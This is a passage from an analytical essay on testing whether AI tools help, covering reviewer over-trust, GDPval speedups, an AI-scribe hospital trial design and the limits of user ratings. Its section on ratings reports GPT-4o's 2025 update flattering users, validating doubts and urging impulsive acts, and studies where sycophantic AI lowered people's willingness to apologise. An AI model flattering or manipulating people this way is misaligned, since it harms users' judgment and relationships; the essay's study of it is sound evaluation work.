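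Now suppose the worker believes that only one draft in a hundred is faulty, so less than a minute of checking seems enough. Measured time falls by about 12 minutes per task, including the time no longer spent on repairs. But 8.5% of the finished work is now faulty, and the extra faults cause a loss of about 46 minutes per task, leaving a net loss of about 34 minutes. A worker who instead thinks faults are ten times as common as they are wastes only about seven minutes per task on unnecessary checking.

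In this model, a better AI can save time without improving the work. If the share of faulty drafts falls from 10% to 5%, a sensible worker checks for about nine minutes instead of 12, and 0.85% of the finished work is still faulty. Quality improves only when drafts become so reliable that checking is no longer worthwhile. Until then, the benefit is saved time, which is a real gain here because no more faults get through than before.

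The exact figures depend on simplifying assumptions, such as that each draft has at most one important fault. But in the model, too much trust makes work look faster and lets more errors through, regardless of exactly how the chance of finding a fault grows with time spent checking.

Lijo tested it on an AI model that reviewed financial briefs drafted by another AI. When 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure and the instructions gave the true rate, no wrong figure reached the finished briefs. When the instructions put the rate at 3%, the reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 drafts, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. In the units of the experiment, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes per brief and caused 135 minutes of later losses. Warning it not to trust the 3% didn't help. This was a small test of one AI model, and the instructions spelled out the consequences,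 so it doesn't show how people behave. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have checked little because a wrong answer in an experiment had little consequence for them.

### From 90 times faster to 1.12 times

GDPval is a set of professional tasks on which OpenAI compared AI models with experts in 44 occupations. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) announced that leading models could complete the tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". The announcement adds that these figures leave out human oversight and the work of putting the results to use, so they don't measure how much faster the whole workflow would be.

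The research paper puts some of that work back. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, give the average time an expert needed for a task as 404 minutes, based on the experts' own reports. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast, which is about four and a half minutes. But an expert took 109 minutes to review a result, and judged GPT-5's work better than the human expert's only 39% of the time. If the expert does the task from scratch whenever the AI's version falls short, the average time is

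4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

and 404 / 360 is 1.12. If the expert instead keeps asking for new versions until one is good enough, the average is (4.5 + 109) / 0.39 ≈ 291 minutes, which makes the workflow 1.39 times as fast. GPT-4o, an older model, was 327 times as fast as an expert on its own, but using it once and then fixing the result made the whole job slower (0.87 times as fast). Experts preferred its work so rarely that most of the review time was wasted.

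These estimates probably understate the benefit of using GPT-5, because they assume that an expert throws away every result that isn't better than a human's. When other experts looked at the rejected work, they most often called it acceptable but weaker. Lijo calculates that if rejected work took no time to fix, the workflow would be about 3.6 times as fast, so the true figure for this workflow is between 1.12 and 3.6. But the calculation assumes that reviewers catch every problem, and it leaves out the harm from disasters. Experts judged that about 3% of GPT-5's failures would have been catastrophic in real use.

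GPT-5 is also an old model, and newer ones would do better. If a model as fast as GPT-5 produced the better work 90% of the time, the same calculation would give a workflow 2.6 times as fast. Even a model that was instant and always right would make the workflow only 3.7 times as fast (404 / 109) if an expert still spent 109 minutes reviewing each result. To go faster, people would have to review more quickly or review less, and reviewing less saves time overall only if the errors it lets through are rare or quick to fix.

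## How should a deployment be tested for whether it helps?

An organisation should give the tool to a randomly chosen group of its people first, then compare them with those still waiting on the result it bought the tool to improve. It should decide beforehand what result would make it stop using the tool. A hospital with a few hundred clinicians can do most of this in six months for a fraction of what the software costs, though it can't detect small changes in rare harms on its own. Asking users whether they like the tool is cheaper, but it can't replace this comparison because people can like a tool that doesn't help them.

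### The procedure

1. Before buying, write down the target outcome and every step that has to happen between the tool and that outcome. A school that buys a lesson planner to improve pupils' knowledge has to say what teachers will do with the saved hour.
2. Choose the primary outcome, and the date for measuring it, before anyone has seen any results.
3. Assign access by chance. If everyone will get the tool eventually, draw lots for the order.
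4. Have reviewers check finished work from both groups without knowing who used the tool. Finished work means the signed note or the merged code, after the user has corrected the AI's draft.
5. If users need to keep or gain a skill, test them without the tool.
6. Measure what the tool costs other people, such as the colleague who reviews the code or the insurer who pays the bill.
7. Set the result that would end the deployment, and name the person who has to act on it.

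The comparison group should get whatever the organisation would provide without the software, which Liu and colleagues call the "bureaucratic counterfactual". A hospital that would otherwise hire human scribes should compare the AI scribe with them, because beating clinicians who type their own notes wouldn't justify choosing it over human scribes.

### A hospital with 400 clinicians

Suppose a hospital wants to give an AI scribe to 400 outpatient clinicians, mainly to make them less exhausted, and promises not to add patients to their schedules. The licences cost $3,000 each per year, or $1.2 million in total.

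The hospital sorts the clinicians into sets by specialty and by how long their notes take now, then randomly chooses half of each set to start using the scribe at once. The other half start six months later. The hospital compares all 200 clinicians in the first group with all 200 in the second, including those who never switch the scribe on, because dropping them would mean comparing only the more enthusiastic clinicians in the first group with everyone in the second. But if only half of the first group use the scribe, the average effect halves, and the hospital would need four times as many clinicians to detect it.

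The primary outcome is work exhaustion after six months, measured with the questionnaire from the Wisconsin trial. Rearranging the earlier formula for note time gives the smallest difference that n clinicians per group can reliably detect:

d = σ × √(15.68 / n)

With 200 clinicians per group, the smallest effect the trial can detect, d, is 0.28 standard deviations. If 30% don't answer the survey, d rises to 0.33. If the standard deviation, σ, is 0.8 points, these effects are 0.22 and 0.27 points. The combined exhaustion score in Wisconsin fell by 0.44 points, so the trial is large enough to detect an effect of that size. But the Wisconsin clinicians were willing users. If the hospital's clinicians used the scribe half as much and got half the benefit, the effect would be 0.22 points, which is at the limit of what the trial could detect.

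The hospital also has to find out whether the signed notes got worse. With patients' consent, it records a random sample of visits in both groups so that reviewers can compare each signed note with what was said. Staff should first put all the notes into one format, because reviewers might otherwise recognise the style of the AI drafts.

Some AI-written clinical notes need a second reviewer. DHInsights' *AI scribes are everywhere in healthcare, but evaluating them is messy* (2025) describes a test in which human evaluators of AI notes agreed only 53.8% of the time. Automatic scores had correlations below 0.2 with the human scores, so software is not a safe replacement for reviewers unless a hospital has checked its scores against theirs.

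Suppose 20% of ordinary notes contain an error that matters, and the hospital won't accept a rise of five percentage points. If the scribe makes no difference, ruling out that rise takes

7.84 × 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05² ≈ 1,000 notes per group

If notes by the same clinician have an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the hospital needs about seven notes from each clinician, or 2,800 in all. If each review takes 20 minutes and a second reviewer reads one note in five, reviewing takes 1,120 hours. At $150 an hour, this costs $168,000, or 14% of the annual licence cost.

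Trainees should also write up a staged visit without the scribe and say what they would do next. If 60 of the 400 are trainees, the hospital can detect only a large loss of skill, about 0.7 standard deviations or more, but that is still better than discovering the problem during a computer outage.

To measure the burden on others, the hospital counts how long colleagues spend reading notes and how many visits it bills at the higher levels. The hospital assigned the scribe at random, so new billing rules or older patients can't explain a clear gap in billing between the groups. Reviewers can use the recordings to check whether the higher codes match the care. The effect on readers is harder to isolate, because clinicians still waiting for the scribe will read their colleagues' AI-drafted notes. To measure it properly, the hospital would have to assign the scribe at random to whole clinics.

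A single hospital can't detect small changes in rare harms, even if it waits longer, because its patients are clustered by clinician. With an intraclass correlation of 0.01, 200 clinicians provide no more information than 200 / 0.01 = 20,000 independent patients, however many patients they see. Detecting a fall in harmful medication errors from 2.0% to 1.8% requires 73,000 independent patients. The hospital could detect a rise from 2.0% to 2.5%, which is a useful safety check.

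| Result | Who can measure it |
|---|---|
| Exhaustion, time spent on notes, billing levels | This hospital, in six months |
| Common errors in signed notes | This hospital, with recordings and reviewers |
| A small change in a rare harm | About five hospitals of this size that define the harm in the same way |
| A fall in yearly departures from 7% to 6% | Nearly 50 hospitals of this size |
| Late diagnoses, emergency admissions, deaths | Many hospitals, with linked insurance claims or registries, because patients also go elsewhere |

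The hospital writes down its decision rule before the first clinician uses the scribe. It might keep the scribe if exhaustion falls by a clear margin and the audit rules out the five-point rise in errors. If the audit finds such a rise, the hospital stops the second group from starting until the vendor fixes the cause. It also needs a rule for an unclear result, which is quite likely. A hospital paying $1.2 million a year could reasonably decide not to renew unless it has found a benefit, though the vendor may argue that no harm was found.

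### Are users' ratings good evidence?

Users are the best source on whether a tool is tiring, confusing or pleasant to work with, but a poor one on effects they can't observe. In the first Kenyan study of AI Consult, Korom and colleagues found that every surveyed clinician thought the tool improved the care they gave, and 75% called the effect substantial. The later trial found no clear benefit to patients, and nobody could have used the survey to distinguish a modest benefit from none.

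In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users liked the update in testing, but OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

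OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good before release, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test (a live comparison of two versions) seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, so it had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval. It chose the latter, completed the release on 25 April, and began to reverse it on 28 April. It has since called the release "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches because of such impressions, even when A/B tests look good.

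A/B tests normally assign users by chance, so better randomisation wouldn't have solved the problem. The test measured whether people liked the answers, and they did. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither statement includes measurements of what happened to users of the flattering version, so the case shows that measuring approval failed to detect behaviour OpenAI considered harmful, but not how much harm that behaviour did.

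Experiments have since tested whether people are worse off with answers they prefer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared flattering and critical AI answers about personal conflicts in three experiments with 2,405 people. In one of them, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own. Those who talked to the flattering AI felt 25% more strongly that they were in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. These effects were larger in the other two experiments, which used invented conflicts that online readers had judged to be the user's fault. Yet across the experiments people rated flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. The experiments measured people's intentions straight after they read an answer or chatted with an AI, and some people with real conflicts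 may have been right not to apologise.

The answers people prefer don't always do harm. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave each person one of four versions of an assistant. When a simulated user argued for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy before agreement was right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version. People found the more accurate version less respectful and less satisfying. But among the 198 people who used an assistant to improve their emails, an AI grader rated the final emails about equally good across all versions. A company choosing by people's ratings would have rejected the more accurate assistant without getting better emails. The versions told to flatter were not rated significantly higher than the ordinary one, so more flattery doesn't necessarily win more approval.

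People also seem to know they are choosing something other than good advice. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Preferring validation can also be reasonable. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three large collections of human judgments of AI answers and found that the preference for validation was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

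Ratings are more informative with a comparison group. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a UK AI Security Institute trial in which 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most about a personal problem and the rest about their hobbies. About 75% of the first group later said they had followed its advice, and these people gave higher ratings for how it had made them feel than those who hadn't. The hobby group showed the same difference, and after two to three weeks wellbeing had changed no more in one group than in the other. Without the hobby group, the higher ratings would have looked like evidence of a benefit.

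Ratings can also rise because people get used to a tool. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people ask an AI for relationship advice on five consecutive days, with or without personalised answers. Changes in how useful the AI seemed and how close people felt to it came more from repeated use than from personalisation. A company that had surveyed only the personalised group might have attributed those changes to personalisation.

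Defenders of user ratings can reply that users know things that no test measures. A doctor knows that she looked at her patient instead of a keyboard, but a trial that counts only minutes and errors won't show that. Users can also recognise flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes some people who warned that ChatGPT's constant validation could isolate its users and others who described real benefits from it. User feedback after the GPT-4o release also helped OpenAI recognise its mistake within two days.

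The reply is right about what users notice, but a single rating records very little of it, and the timing of the rating also matters. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with Claude, found about 50 cases in which people sent messages the AI had drafted or coached to partners, relatives or others close to them. Many of these people regretted it afterwards. Such cases were very rare, but a rating given before the message was sent would have missed any later regret.

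The hospital should ask clinicians in both groups how exhausted they are, rather than asking users whether the scribe helped, and ask again months later. It should also treat complaints as leads for its auditors. If even one clinician reports that the scribe keeps dropping medication changes, the auditors know to check for that error.

### What the published frameworks require

Hospitals already have published guidance on testing AI scribes, but the main frameworks don't require evidence about patients' health. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American non-profit, recommends about 30 measures in its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*. They cover time, satisfaction, exhaustion, note errors, speech recognition for different accents, consent, privacy and revenue. The measure closest to patients' health is the cost per quality-adjusted life year, which is a year of life weighted by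 how healthy the person is. CHAI lists this as a calculation to make before deployment, and warns against claiming better outcomes for patients unless someone has measured them.

CHAI is candid about the limits of its measures. It says that clinicians' preference for AI summaries is no proxy for correctness, safety or benefit to patients, and that saved time is not sufficient evidence of any of them. But some of its benchmarks are easy to misuse:

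- It suggests a cut of about 15% in documentation time compared with the period before the scribe. Nabla would have met this benchmark in the UCLA trial, though it saved only 9.5% compared with the control group.
- It suggests a fall in exhaustion of at least 0.44 points, the average result in Wisconsin. A hospital whose scribe worked exactly as well would miss this about half the time by chance.
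- It suggests a target of zero known significant errors in signed notes. A hospital can meet that target by not looking for errors.

The framework's best feature is its action thresholds, which come close to the stopping rule in the procedure above. For example, any error in a signed note that could cause moderate or severe harm triggers a safety review, and a large gap in speech recognition between patient groups can halt expansion to the affected groups. These thresholds cover only safety and fairness, so none would end the use of a scribe that is harmless but provides no benefit.

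*A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* (Biro, Pines and colleagues, 2026) is more useful for finding out why a scribe fails. Two of its five authors work for the scribe company Suki. The paper distinguishes between the speech and language models, the screen on which clinicians check drafts, and the clinic where they work. A wrong dose may end up in a note because the room was noisy, the model invented it, or a crowded layout kept the doctor from noticing it, and each problem needs a different fix.

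In an invented example from Biro and colleagues, a health system chooses between two AI scribes. It tests both on standard cases, watches clinicians correct drafts, and then pilots them in a few clinics, measuring documentation time, after-hours work, coding patterns and visit length. The example includes no group without a scribe, so the health system would learn which product is better but not whether either is worth having. Biro and colleagues acknowledge that they left out patient safety and the views of patients and clinicians.

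### Objections to outcome trials

The second Kenyan trial suggests that trials of outcomes can be practical when the outcomes appear quickly, although many managers will say such trials are too slow and expensive. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025 and counted treatment failures within 14 days. The results were published in June 2026, but most of that wait came after the last patient's 14 days had ended, and a hospital testing its own tool doesn't have to wait for a journal.

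The objection is stronger for slow outcomes, such as late cancer diagnoses, and for small clinics. A practice with ten doctors can't run a useful trial alone, and it can't safely rely on the vendor's figures either. Liu and colleagues cite a widely used sepsis warning system that, in outside tests, missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Small practices would do better to join a shared trial, each contributing a few clinicians.

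A second objection is that the AI model will have changed before the results arrive. The Kenyan trial tested a tool built on GPT-4o, which was already old when the article appeared. One answer is to test a practice instead of a particular model, such as having clinicians write notes with the vendor's current scribe and check them in a certain way. The hospital can let the vendor update the software during the trial and record which version produced each note. The result then applies to that way of working, though a later update could still introduce a new kind of error. Biro and colleagues recommend tracking versions and repeating the same tests over time. A hospital could run each new version on a fixed set of recorded visits before clinicians use it.

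The hospital could also keep randomising. Each clinician could work without the scribe for one randomly chosen week per quarter, so that about 30 of the 400 would be without it at any time. The hospital would then always have a current comparison for time and errors. This wouldn't work for exhaustion or skill, which change too slowly for a week off to show much. For updates, a vendor could give the new version to a random half of clinicians first, as in an A/B test, provided that somebody audits the notes as well as asking clinicians whether they like them.

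The hardest objection to answer is that users refuse to join a control group that works without the AI, as METR found with software developers. Refusal is some evidence of value, since developers who turn down paid work to keep using AI evidently care a lot about having it. If their employer bought the tool to make work more pleasant, their preference counts as a benefit, but it doesn't show that the software they write is more reliable.

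A hospital is easier to test in because most of its clinicians don't yet have the tool. It can rarely train 400 people in the same week, so some have to wait, and drawing lots is a fair way to decide who. Once everyone depends on a tool, good tests are harder to design. METR suggests shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. It also considers assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI. Developers could then no longer hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part. An organisation can also compare two tools, as in the trial of Fable 5 against Opus 4.6.

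A last option is to let everyone use the scribe and randomly choose half to receive extra training and reminders. If this raises use in that half from 30% to 60%, only three in ten of those clinicians have changed what they do, so the difference between the groups is about 30% of the scribe's full effect. No one is denied the scribe, but the trial needs about 11 times as many people (1 / 0.3²) as one in which everyone in one group uses it and no one in the other does. For most outcomes, 400 clinicians would be too few.
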